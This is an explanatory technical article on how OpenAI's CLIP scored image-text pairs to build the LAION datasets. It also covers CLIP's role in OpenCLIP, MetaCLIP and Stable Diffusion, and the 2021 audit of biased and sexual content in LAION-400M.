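# Alec Radford's CLIP as infrastructure for open image models and web-scale datasets

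## How CLIP works and how it selected the LAION datasets

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text matches an image. OpenAI introduced it in January 2021. Within months, volunteers outside the company were using it to select hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Their collections, LAION-400M and LAION-5B, later supplied the training data for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

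Alec Radford is the first of twelve names on the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In it, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described the method, and they released code and trained weights, the numbers a finished network runs on. Other people made the LAION datasets, and none of the sixteen researchers on the LAION-5B paper lists an affiliation with OpenAI.

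OpenAI published the smaller CLIP models first and larger ones later. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the CLIP repository under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. OpenAI did not publish the training code, as Christoph Schuhmann, who led the LAION project, pointed out when announcing the project's first dataset (Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*).

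OpenAI also kept the training data private, as its *Model Card* for CLIP states. The company had collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching public web sources for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. The queries were all the words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, plus common word pairs, the titles of much-searched articles and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database. OpenAI took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that popular subjects would not crowd out rare ones. Anyone who wanted to imitate CLIP therefore had no comparable open dataset to train on. Schuhmann put the largest open collections of captioned images at around ten million pairs.

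### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP consists of two separate networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder does the same for a text. OpenAI built some image encoders as ResNets, an older design, and others as Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. LAION used a Vision Transformer called ViT-B/32, whose patches measure 32 pixels a side and whose embeddings hold 512 numbers. The text encoder is a Transformer that reads up to 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both encoders end with a linear step that produces embeddings of the same length in a shared space, so a program can compare any image with any text.

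CLIP compares an image with a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction on a scale from -1 to 1. This value is the pair's CLIP score.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to write out each caption word for word, and it learned slowly. Picking the right caption from a list turned out to be a much cheaper lesson. In each training step the program takes a batch of N pairs, embeds all N images and all N texts, and computes the full N × N table of similarities. N entries in the table belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. With OpenAI's batch of 32,768 pairs, that makes about 1.07 billion entries, of which 32,768 are real matches. Write s_ij for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, and α for a scale factor. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is then

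L = −(1/2N) · Σ_i [ log( e^(α·s_ii) / Σ_j e^(α·s_ij) ) + log( e^(α·s_ii) / Σ_j e^(α·s_ji) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all N texts. The second is the probability of the right image for text i, out of all N images. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions. OpenAI's launch post, *CLIP*, describes the first half as predicting which of 32,768 texts came with a given image.

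The scale α is learned. It began at 1/0.07, or about 14, and OpenAI capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. The released models are at this cap. Their outputs are cosine similarities times 100, according to the usage notes in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with one text and 0.20 with another. At a scale of 100, these become logits (the exponents in the formula) of 30 and 20, and the first text receives 1 / (1 + e^−10) of the probability, about 99.995%. At the initial scale, it would receive 81%. The probability also depends on the number of wrong texts. Against 32,767 wrong texts that all scored 0.20, the right one at 0.30 would get only about 40%, but with a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.1 it would again get nearly 100%.

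Adding the same constant c to every similarity in the table leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by e^(αc), and the factor cancels. A score of 0.30 against 0.20 therefore counts the same as 0.80 against 0.70. Training rewards the gaps between competing pairings and gives no absolute score, such as 0.3, a fixed meaning. In the sample output in OpenAI's repository, the program scores a picture of a diagram as 99.3% "a diagram", 0.4% "a dog" and 0.3% "a cat". These percentages imply that "a diagram" leads "a dog" by about 0.055 in cosine similarity, but they don't show whether "a diagram" scored 0.2 or 0.3.

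This loss differs from a filter in a second way. The scores of two real pairs, say s_11 and s_22, never appear in the same fraction, because the loss compares a pair only with mismatched pairs that share its image or its text. CLIP filtering keeps only the pairs whose CLIP score exceeds a fixed threshold, so it ranks unrelated pairs against each other. The training does not guarantee that this works. It may still work well, but someone has to look at the results and choose the threshold.

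### From web pages to image-text pairs

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit that grew out of a Discord chat server. It released LAION-400M, with 413 million pairs, in August 2021 and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion, in March 2022. According to *LAION-400M* (2021), LAION built the first dataset because no public dataset was large enough to train a model like CLIP from scratch. According to *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, researchers and developers built LAION-5B without pay, and Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored the work. The pipelines for the two datasets are similar and run roughly as follows.

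1. LAION starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit public archive of web pages whose recent snapshots cover about 3 billion pages each. It reads only the metadata files, which list every page's links and image tags, and takes each image that has alt-text, the text that a web page attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines.
2. For LAION-5B, a language detector called CLD3 sorts the alt-texts into English, other languages, and texts whose language it cannot settle.
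3. Rented machines download the images. For LAION-5B about 300 small cloud servers ran in parallel, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate 50 billion links take between four and six months, which fits the collection period of September 2021 to January 2022.
4. The program drops pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image, oversized files that might crash the software, and repeats. In LAION-400M a repeat meant the same address with the same text, so one picture hosted at two addresses counted twice.
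5. CLIP embeds what is left, and the program computes each pair's CLIP score.
6. Pairs below the threshold go.

The text that CLIP scored in the fifth step often did not describe the image. Buschek and Thorp's independent study of LAION-5B, *Models All The Way Down*, traced about 155 million pairs to Pinterest, 140 million to the shopping platform Shopify and 72 million to SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. Shopify's merchants write alt-text with search rankings in mind, and SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with the words on the slide. A high CLIP score means that the image matches this sort of text, so the text may still be a poor caption.

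For LAION-400M, Schuhmann and the other volunteers tried several thresholds, looked at how well the texts fitted the images, and settled on 0.3 as the cautious choice, although 0.28 and 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases". LAION-5B used lower thresholds of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else. In *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the larger dataset, Beaumont (2022) also attributes the thresholds to human inspection. Buschek and Thorp instead say that LAION trained a model on samples from Common Crawl and compared it on standard benchmarks. Beaumont's account is more reliable on this point because he helped build the dataset.

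A slightly different cut-off for CLIP similarity would have been equally defensible, but it would have changed LAION-5B substantially. Buschek and Thorp found that about 16% of the dataset's pairs score within 0.01 of the cut-off. Raising it by that much would have removed 937 million pairs, more than twice the size of LAION-400M. They counted only 22,645 pairs with scores above 0.5.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) computed the scores with ViT-B/32, a modest CLIP model. In the full *LAION-5B* paper, they explain that OpenAI's larger models were not yet available when the work began, and that they used ViT-B/32 throughout for consistency. OpenAI had trained CLIP for English, so for other languages Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual version of ViT-B/32 by Carlsson and colleagues. That model needed its own threshold, as one would expect if the level of the scores has no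 fixed meaning.

CLIP filtering removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs form three subsets: 2.32 billion with English text, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages (most often Russian, at 10.6%, and French, at 7.4%), and 1.27 billion whose language the detector could not determine, many of them names of products and places. The language sorting was rough. Buschek and Thorp found 34 million captions labelled as Luxembourgish, a language of about 300,000 speakers, and most of those they looked at were in English or some other language. The label also determined which model and threshold applied, so an English caption labelled as another language had to pass the multilingual model at 0.26 instead of the English one at 0.28.

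Schuhmann reports that a hand check of 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M found three bad captions. That is a very good result for text scraped from the web, though "bad" is a lenient standard and the check covered only pairs the filter had kept.

LAION distributed links to images rather than the images themselves. Each entry of LAION-5B consists of an image's web address, its alt-text, its width and height, its CLIP score, and scores for watermarks and sexual content. LAION licensed this metadata for free use, but copyright in the images stayed with its holders. Users fetch the images with a LAION program called img2dataset, which takes about a week on ten machines. If a host deletes an image or a website disappears, anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards can't get those images. LAION also did not save the raw data, so no record remains of the roughly 44 billion pairs that fell below the threshold,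 and a researcher would have to repeat the crawl to study them.

### CLIP's other jobs in the pipeline

LAION reused the embeddings for nearly everything else, starting with the NSFW ("not safe for work") tag, an automatic label for sexual content. For LAION-400M, the program compared each image's embedding with those of a list of category words, including "selfie", "landscape", "porn" and "sex". It tagged the image "NSFW" if the two closest words were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. This is zero-shot classification, which sorts images into named classes without training on labelled examples of them.

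Schuhmann describes the tag as tuned to flag too much rather than too little. In a hand check of 3,456 images, the tag flagged 73 harmless ones, but it also missed 8 of the 12 that were sexual. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but if 8 in 3,456 held across the full dataset, it would contain nearly a million untagged sexual images. Schuhmann concluded that the total was low enough "to make this not an issue".

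The filter for illegal content relied on the NSFW tag. Among images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE", the program deleted those whose text contained words related to children or teenagers. It then compared the image embeddings with category texts and deleted an image if either of its two closest matches was about minors. A last pass did the same for animals. These checks must have been confined to the flagged images, since otherwise they would have deleted every ordinary photograph of a child or a dog. An image that the NSFW tag missed therefore never reached the check for minors. Schuhmann inspected images that the filter had removed and found many harmless ones, which is evidence that the filter deleted too much but doesn't show how much illegal content it missed. LAION later cited these steps as its measures against child sexual abuse material. Beaumont gives less detail for LAION-5B, saying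 only that CLIP embeddings of images and texts were used to filter out illegal content as far as possible.

The NSFW tag changed between LAION-400M and LAION-5B. In LAION-5B, it is a score between 0 and 1 from a small neural network that takes CLIP embeddings as input. To train a detector, LAION searched LAION-400M for images whose embeddings were close to keywords for five categories, from "neutral" to "porn", and added some images from art collections, for a total of 682,000 examples. The first detector took pixels as input. LAION then replaced it with the network that uses embeddings from ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models. Beaumont reports 96% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images. That test set was balanced between safe and unsafe images, whereas the detector flags about 3% of LAION-5B, so the accuracy figure does not give an error count for the dataset. Higher accuracy would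 not remove the detector's dependence on CLIP. CLIP helped choose the training examples and also supplies the input, so images that it represents badly are liable to be missing from the training set and misclassified by the detector.

The search index is the part of the release that outsiders could use most directly. LAION computed ViT-L/14 embeddings for every image, which took 32 high-end graphics processors a week and produced 9 terabytes of data. It compressed the embeddings to 800 gigabytes, about 128 bytes per image, and arranged them for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the items whose embeddings lie closest to that of a given image or text. Visitors to LAION's website could type a phrase or upload a picture and see the nearest matches in the dataset. LAION also used this kind of search itself, for instance to collect watermarked pictures for its watermark detector with prompts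 such as "cat watermark".

The aesthetic score came last and is the simplest of the four. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes a linear model that multiplies each number in an image's ViT-L/14 embedding by a learned weight and adds the results to predict how a person would rate the image from 1 to 10. The model was trained on ratings of 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from an amateur photography contest site. Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but chose the linear one because its rankings looked best "in our subjective view". About 600 million of the English pairs score 5 or higher, but only 12 million score 6 or higher. Buschek and Thorp point out that a handful of users supplied most of the ratings for the AI-generated images, as the people who compiled those ratings acknowledge.

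Apart from the filter for illegal content, none of these scores was used to remove anything from LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged offensive material but left it in, partly so that researchers could study how to curate such data, and let users decide what to exclude. Besides the NSFW score, they ran Q16, another classifier built on CLIP embeddings, which looks for violence, degradation and similar content. They warned that the tags were too unreliable to yield a safe subset, strongly recommended the dataset for academic research only, and in the appendix ruled out using the data as it stood for any model in production. OpenAI had likewise declared every deployed use of CLIP out of scope. By August 2022, however, Schuhmann reported that LAION had given the 600 million highest-rated English pairs to the team behind Stable Diffusion, who trained the first version of the image generator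 on them. LAION has since issued Re-LAION-5B, a revised version of the dataset with safety fixes.

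## OpenCLIP's replications and Stable Diffusion's text encoder

Gabriel Ilharco, Mitchell Wortsman and other researchers released OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training CLIP-like models, in July 2021. OpenAI had kept its own training code private. LAION-400M, a dataset about as large as OpenAI's, followed a month later, so outsiders could now try to reproduce CLIP from scratch.

Schuhmann and colleagues did this on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, using 128 to 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs. They trained three of OpenAI's architectures on LAION-400M with OpenAI's settings, and two of them again on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's released ones by zero-shot classification, mainly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They also tested on ObjectNet, whose makers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. Those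 pictures did not come from the web, so they are unlikely to be in OpenAI's or LAION's training data.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's 400M pairs | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 62.9% | 43.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 65.7% | 48.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400M pairs | 68.3% | 55.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 67.0% | 51.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400M pairs | 75.6% | 69.0% |
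| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.8% | 59.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.2% | 65.5% |

OpenCLIP's smallest model performs about as well as OpenAI's, but the gap widens with model size, from 0.3 points to 9.1 on ObjectNet. Longer training on LAION-400M closed only part of the ImageNet gap. ViT-L/14 reached 73.9% after 34 billion examples, counting repeats, whereas OpenAI had trained on 12.8 billion. Coming within half a point of OpenAI on ImageNet took nearly six times as many distinct image-text pairs, and ObjectNet still lagged by 3.5 points. LAION's data also had strengths. On a version of ImageNet made of sketches, the LAION-400M ViT-B/32 scored 49.4% and OpenAI's scored 42.3%.

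Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, measured this pattern more systematically. They trained OpenCLIP models of five sizes, on up to 1,520 A100 GPUs, and fitted the error rate E to a power law, E = βC^α, where C is the amount of computation used in training. A more negative α means that errors fall faster as computation increases. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for OpenCLIP's, so ten times the computation removes about 31% of the errors with OpenAI's data and 22% with LAION's. On Flickr30K, which tests finding the right picture for a caption, OpenCLIP's models improved faster, with an α of −0.19 against −0.10 for OpenAI's, so ten times the computation removes about 35% of the errors with LAION's data and 21% with OpenAI's.

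The slopes for OpenAI are rough because they are fitted to only the three models that OpenAI released in matching architectures. But the difference between the tasks also appears without curve fitting. On MS-COCO, another captioned set, ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B placed the right picture among its top five for 71.1% of captions, against 61.1% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Cherti and colleagues used larger batches than OpenAI, but found that this changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and concluded that the data was the likely cause of the difference. They suspected that OpenAI's search queries had favoured ImageNet-like subjects, and that LAION's CLIP filter had favoured pairs suited to retrieval.

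### How independent the replication is

OpenCLIP's networks are trained from scratch and contain none of OpenAI's weights. But LAION used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to choose the image-text pairs the networks were trained on. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, call this a form of distillation, the technique of training one network on the outputs of another. The comparison is only partly fair, because ordinary distillation passes on detailed outputs for every example, while the filter passes on a single yes or no per pair, although it did so for some 50 billion pairs.

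A replication could therefore succeed partly because OpenAI's model had already cleaned the data. Ruling that out requires reproducing CLIP's results with data that no CLIP model selected. Radford and colleagues had made a small start in the original paper by training one model on a filtered part of YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs, and another on an equally large sample of their own data. The two models did about equally well overall but differed by more than 10% on some specialised tests, with the Flickr model better at birds and flowers and the other better at cars and pets. Radford and colleagues concluded that any reasonably filtered collection would do. But they had not shown this at full size, and their own dataset already contained the Flickr pictures.

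Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the full-size test. Their MetaCLIP rebuilds OpenAI's selection method from the few sentences about it in the CLIP paper. They first recreated OpenAI's list of 500,000 search terms. A program looks for these terms in alt-texts from Common Crawl and discards any text that contains none, which removes about half of the English image-text pairs. The remaining 1.6 billion pairs contained 5.6 billion matches. Of the terms on the list, 16,000 (3.2%) accounted for 94.5% of the matches, and 114,000 had no matches.

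The next step, balancing, evens this out without using the images. Let n be the number of matches for an entry and t a cap, which OpenAI had set at 20,000. Each match selects its pair with probability t/n, or with certainty if n is below t. The word "photo" has 54 million matches, so each one has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of selecting its pair. A pair stays if any of its entries selects it. Balancing therefore always keeps a pair captioned "photo of a" followed by the name of a rare beetle, but almost always drops one captioned "untitled photo".

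Xu and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 on 400 million pairs selected in this way, using OpenAI's training settings, and obtained the following results. The MS-COCO column shows how often a model matches images and captions correctly, by a stricter standard than the top-five figure above.

| Data for ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ObjectNet | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400M pairs | 75.5% | 68.9% | 46.4% |
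| LAION-400M (OpenCLIP) | 72.7% | 59.7% | 51.3% |
| MetaCLIP, 400M pairs | 76.2% | 69.2% | 51.9% |

MetaCLIP's results are much better evidence than OpenCLIP's that CLIP's results do not depend on OpenAI's data. MetaCLIP's dataset and LAION-400M both come from Common Crawl and are the same size, yet only LAION's model falls nine points behind on ObjectNet, so the way LAION selected its pairs is the most likely cause. The MS-COCO column is evidence against Cherti and colleagues' guess that the CLIP filter had made LAION's data good for retrieval, because MetaCLIP has the same advantage over OpenAI without such a filter. Perhaps Common Crawl's alt-text suits these tests better than whatever sources OpenAI used.

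LAION's lack of balancing, rather than its CLIP filter, may have held it back. In a separate comparison with ViT-B/32, Xu and colleagues reached 57.4% on ImageNet with unselected English pairs. Matching the pairs against the list raised accuracy to 60.8%, and balancing them as well raised it by more, to 65.5%. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs without balancing reached only 61.9%, despite using four times as much data. Neither team built a dataset with both a CLIP filter and balancing, which would show how much harm the filter does by itself.

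MetaCLIP is also partly opaque. Xu and colleagues had to estimate two of the thresholds used to build the list, and their pipeline removes images with an internal Meta classifier for 96 types of dangerous content. They did publish the selection code and the distribution of the data over the entries. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages, with a separate list and cap for each. The paper repeats the objection to CLIP filtering that anyone who filters with another company's model gets a mix of data they can't trace or control.

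### How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture

Stable Diffusion needs only half of CLIP, the text encoder. The generator's design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, first shrinks each picture. In Stable Diffusion 1 an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers than before. In training, the program adds random noise ε to the compressed image, which gives a noisy version z_t, where t indicates how much noise there is. A second network, the U-Net, then has to predict the noise from z_t and the caption y. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

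L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here ε_θ is the U-Net's noise prediction and τ is the text encoder. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder, τ, together with the U-Net. For Stable Diffusion 1, the developers instead took the already trained text encoder from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and froze it. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group where the model originated, credits this idea to the paper on Imagen, a Google image generator. The U-Net learned to draw from LAION's images, but because the encoder was frozen, that training could not change how prompts were converted into numbers, which the encoder had learned from OpenAI's private data.

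Stable Diffusion's text encoder has 77 positions, one more than the CLIP paper mentions. Two hold markers for the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the prompt. The programming notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter". If each of its six words is one token, the prompt and markers fill eight positions, and the program fills the other 69 with padding. The encoder turns each position into a vector of 768 numbers. Of these vectors, a CLIP score uses only the one at the end marker, but Stable Diffusion passes all 77 to the U-Net.

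The U-Net combines them with the picture by cross-attention, which works out how much each token should affect each part of the image:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y) and V = W_V · τ(y)

φ(z_t) is the U-Net's current representation of the noisy picture, and the three W are matrices that it learns in training. Each cell of the picture supplies a row of Q, the queries, and each token a row of K, the keys, and of V, the values. The product QKᵀ scores every cell against every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores from growing with that length, and softmax turns each cell's 77 scores into weights that add up to 1. The cell then receives the values of the tokens mixed in those proportions. Where the animal is taking shape, "otter" should get a large weight, while "watercolor" ought to matter nearly everywhere.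 At the finest resolution this means 4,096 cells times 77 tokens, and the U-Net repeats the calculation in several layers at every step.

The notebook also sets a guidance scale of 7.5. At each step the program makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and computes

ε_guided = ε_empty + 7.5 · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

This exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. The developers removed the caption from 10% of the training examples for versions 1-3 and 1-4 to prepare the model for empty texts. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the 64 × 64 grid into a picture.

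CompVis lists the training data for each version. Version 1-1 ran for 237,000 steps on LAION-2B at 256 × 256 pixels, then for 194,000 at 512 × 512 on LAION-High-Resolution, a subset of 170 million large images. Version 1-2 continued for 515,000 steps on a subset with an aesthetic score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. Version 1-3 added 195,000 steps to version 1-2 on the same subset. Version 1-4 also started from version 1-2, but added 225,000 steps on a later subset, LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+. At the stated batch size of 2,048, the first stage of version 1-1 covered about 485 million images, a fifth of LAION-2B. Of all the steps behind version 1-4, 63% used images selected by their LAION aesthetic score, which is computed from CLIP embeddings.

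### Limits on prompt length and word binding

The 77-token limit is hard to raise because OpenAI's encoder learned a separate vector for each position, as *FineLIP* (2025) explains. Software has to cut off or split longer prompts. The encoder's useful range may be even shorter. *Long-CLIP* (2024) tested CLIP on increasingly long portions of a caption and found that its accuracy at retrieving the right picture hardly rose beyond about 20 tokens. *FineLIP* therefore keeps the first 20 position vectors and stretches the other 57 fourfold, for a total of 248. The 20-token estimate comes from retrieval, where a single vector has to represent the whole caption. Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token, so later words may well affect its output more than this test suggests.

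Word binding, the matching of each description to the right object, is a more visible weakness. CompVis gives "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as the sort of prompt that Stable Diffusion handles badly. Part of the problem is that the text encoder bases each token's vector on the tokens before it but not on those after it, as *Magnet* (2024) points out. In "a green bag and a red apple", the vector for "red" therefore carries traces of "green". *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) demonstrates this by generating a picture of "a red apple" with that phrase's vectors from the longer prompt, instead of the vectors it gets when encoded alone. The apple came out with large green patches.

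*Magnet* combined 60 familiar objects with seven colours and found that the encoder also ties some objects to their usual colour, so that "blue banana" behaves differently from "yellow banana". *TIE* (2026) derives two measures from the encoder, one for the risk that a requested object goes missing and one for how strongly a description attaches to its object.

These experiments make it seem clearer than it is how much of this is CLIP's fault. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reports that CLIP did no better than chance at deciding which of two objects had which colour, although it recognised shapes 91% of the time. Stable Diffusion sometimes got the colours right, even though it uses CLIP's text encoder. This may be because the encoder's 77 token vectors preserve information that is lost in the single vector used to compute a CLIP score. But the paper also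 cites an earlier finding that Imagen got worse at colours and positions when its developers replaced its language model with CLIP's text encoder, which suggests that CLIP is at fault.

The image network also causes errors. The 2022 study of the green bag also found misdirected cross-attention, in which the word "bird" influenced a bear's mouth and gave it a beak. *DifFRACT* (2026) treats leaking colours as a standard fault of diffusion models in general. For prompts with a red and a blue object, the researchers amplified weak "red" signals they had found feeding into the blue object. The blue object turned red in 25% of the images, and the surroundings turned red more often. A better text encoder should reduce such mix-ups but probably won't end them.

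### Later encoders and what outsiders can audit

Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022, replaced OpenAI's text encoder with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. Cherti and colleagues had trained that architecture on LAION-2B and reached 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet, higher than any CLIP model OpenAI had released. A similar setup in NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion* documentation loads ViT-H/14 weights labelled as trained on LAION-2B, keeps them frozen, and uses the output of the second-to-last layer. The text input is still limited to 77 tokens, as it was with OpenAI's encoder.

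Later models went back to using OpenAI's CLIP, alongside other encoders. SDXL, released in July 2023, concatenates the token vectors of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with those of a still larger OpenCLIP model, ViT-bigG/14. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, keeps both and adds T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text. Several of Stable Diffusion's original developers released FLUX.1 in August 2024 through their company, Black Forest Labs. It uses T5 for the token vectors and only a single summary vector from OpenAI's CLIP.

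In 2025 some leading developers dropped CLIP. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August, encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev], from November, uses a model by the French company Mistral. Other models still included CLIP, such as HiDream-I1, from April, which combines both of SDXL's CLIP encoders with T5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Older generators that rely on CLIP also remain in use, and in October 2026 *TIE* described CLIP's text encoders as widely used.

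These changes affect how easily researchers can investigate why a prompt produces a certain picture. If a word gives stereotyped results in Stable Diffusion 1, a researcher can search LAION for the pictures used to train the U-Net, but cannot search the private captions used to train OpenAI's encoder. Both parts of Stable Diffusion 2 were trained on LAION data, so the researcher can search for both the pictures and the captions. SDXL uses one encoder of each kind.

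Even open data can be only partly inspected, because links stop working. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports recovering only 8.77 million of 12.8 million pairs (69%) from DataComp, a similar collection of links from Common Crawl.

OpenCLIP trained its models on public data, but some newer image models use language models with undisclosed training data as their text encoders. T5 was trained on C4, a public collection of web text, whereas Alibaba and Mistral released only the weights of the models used in Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. As with OpenAI's CLIP, outsiders can run and test these text encoders but can't inspect their training data.

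## What the 2021 audit found and what the CLIP filter keeps

About two months after LAION-400M's release, outside researchers Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) published an audit of it, *Multimodal datasets*. They reported pornography, rape scenes, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes in the dataset, and argued that LAION should not have used CLIP as its filter.

The auditors began by entering everyday words into LAION's search portal on 12 September 2021. "Big", "small", "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Results of such searches included rape scenes and doctored pictures of female celebrities. Searches such as "CEO", "terrorist", "African" and "European" returned results that the auditors considered Eurocentric and potentially white-supremacist.

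These searches prove that the dataset linked to such images, but not that the images were common, because the portal shows only the few matches that CLIP ranks closest. If CLIP associates "aunty" with pornography, pornography will come up first even if nearly every picture captioned "aunty" is a family photograph. Birhane and colleagues raised this problem themselves and followed the searches with a count that did not depend on the search engine.

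### The count over all captions

The auditors downloaded the metadata for the whole dataset and picked out the captions that contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina". Then they checked whether the caption or the image's web address also contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and an obscenity. For each matching image-caption pair, they looked up LAION's CLIP-based NSFW tag.

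| Search word | Captions found | With a listed term | Tagged NSFW | Tagged UNSURE | Tagged UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

For "Desi", 34.1% of the captions contained a listed term, but the tag marked only 1.4% of those pairs as NSFW. The share marked either NSFW or "UNSURE" was 21% for "Desi" and 62% for "Latina".

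The word list is so crude that a shop's listing for an adult-size nun costume would count as sexual. If the program also matched parts of words, "hot" would have matched every "photo" and "hotel", which are both common in web addresses. The auditors didn't count a neutral word, such as "Norwegian", for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the 34.1% is noise.

The table doesn't give an error rate for the NSFW tag either, because the tag is based on the image, while the word list is applied to the text. The auditors found many harmless pictures with obscene captions, which an image-based tag could not be expected to catch. They concluded that a filter should examine both image and text, as Google's had done for an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions.

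Listed terms appear in 25,201 pairs, or 0.006% of the dataset, which is consistent with LAION's estimate that under 1% of the dataset was sexual. But an average over the whole dataset is a poor guide to what a model learns from the captions that mention Latina women. For those captions, the count is good reason to worry, even after allowing generously for false matches.

### The case against CLIP as a filter

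Part of the auditors' argument rests on OpenAI's own tests. In section 7.1 of the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues used CLIP to classify 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. Besides ordinary labels for race and gender, the options included four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave non-human labels to 4.9% of all faces, but to about 14% of Black faces and less than 8% of those in every other group. It gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

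The audit misquotes this result by giving 14% as the rate for all seven labels, when it covers only the non-human ones. CLIP gave crime labels to another 16.4% of Black faces, for a total of about 31%. The total for White faces was 30%, because CLIP gave them crime labels more often than it did any other group (24.9%). The racial disparity the auditors had in mind is therefore in the non-human labels.

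It is hard to predict the filter's behavior from these figures, because CLIP had to pick one label from a fixed list in the test, while the LAION filter uses only a threshold. The results depended heavily on the list. When Radford and colleagues added the label "child", the share of children aged three to nine with a crime or non-human label fell from 35% to 4.3%.

The auditors also cited CLIP's model card, in which OpenAI ruled out deployed uses and called untested deployment potentially harmful. OpenAI advised against using CLIP for languages other than English and warned that the training data overrepresented richer countries and younger, male internet users. The card does not mention dataset filtering, and Birhane and colleagues wrote only that one "might argue" that CLIP was never intended for it.

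The 2021 audit's best-known evidence is a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The auditors wrote two captions for it and scored both with CLIP. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, and a caption that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" scored 0.31. With LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, the filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. Barack Obama's official portrait gave a similar result. A plain description of him as a former president scored below 0.3, and a caption that called him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

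So a caption can pass the filter without being true or decent, and the filter can give the worse of two captions for the same picture a higher score. The examples do not show that the word "housewife" raised the score, because the sexist caption also mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture but missing from the accurate caption. A cleaner test would compare "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit" with "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit". The Obama captions have the same flaw, since the mention of Kenya points to him specifically, while "a former president" fits dozens of men.

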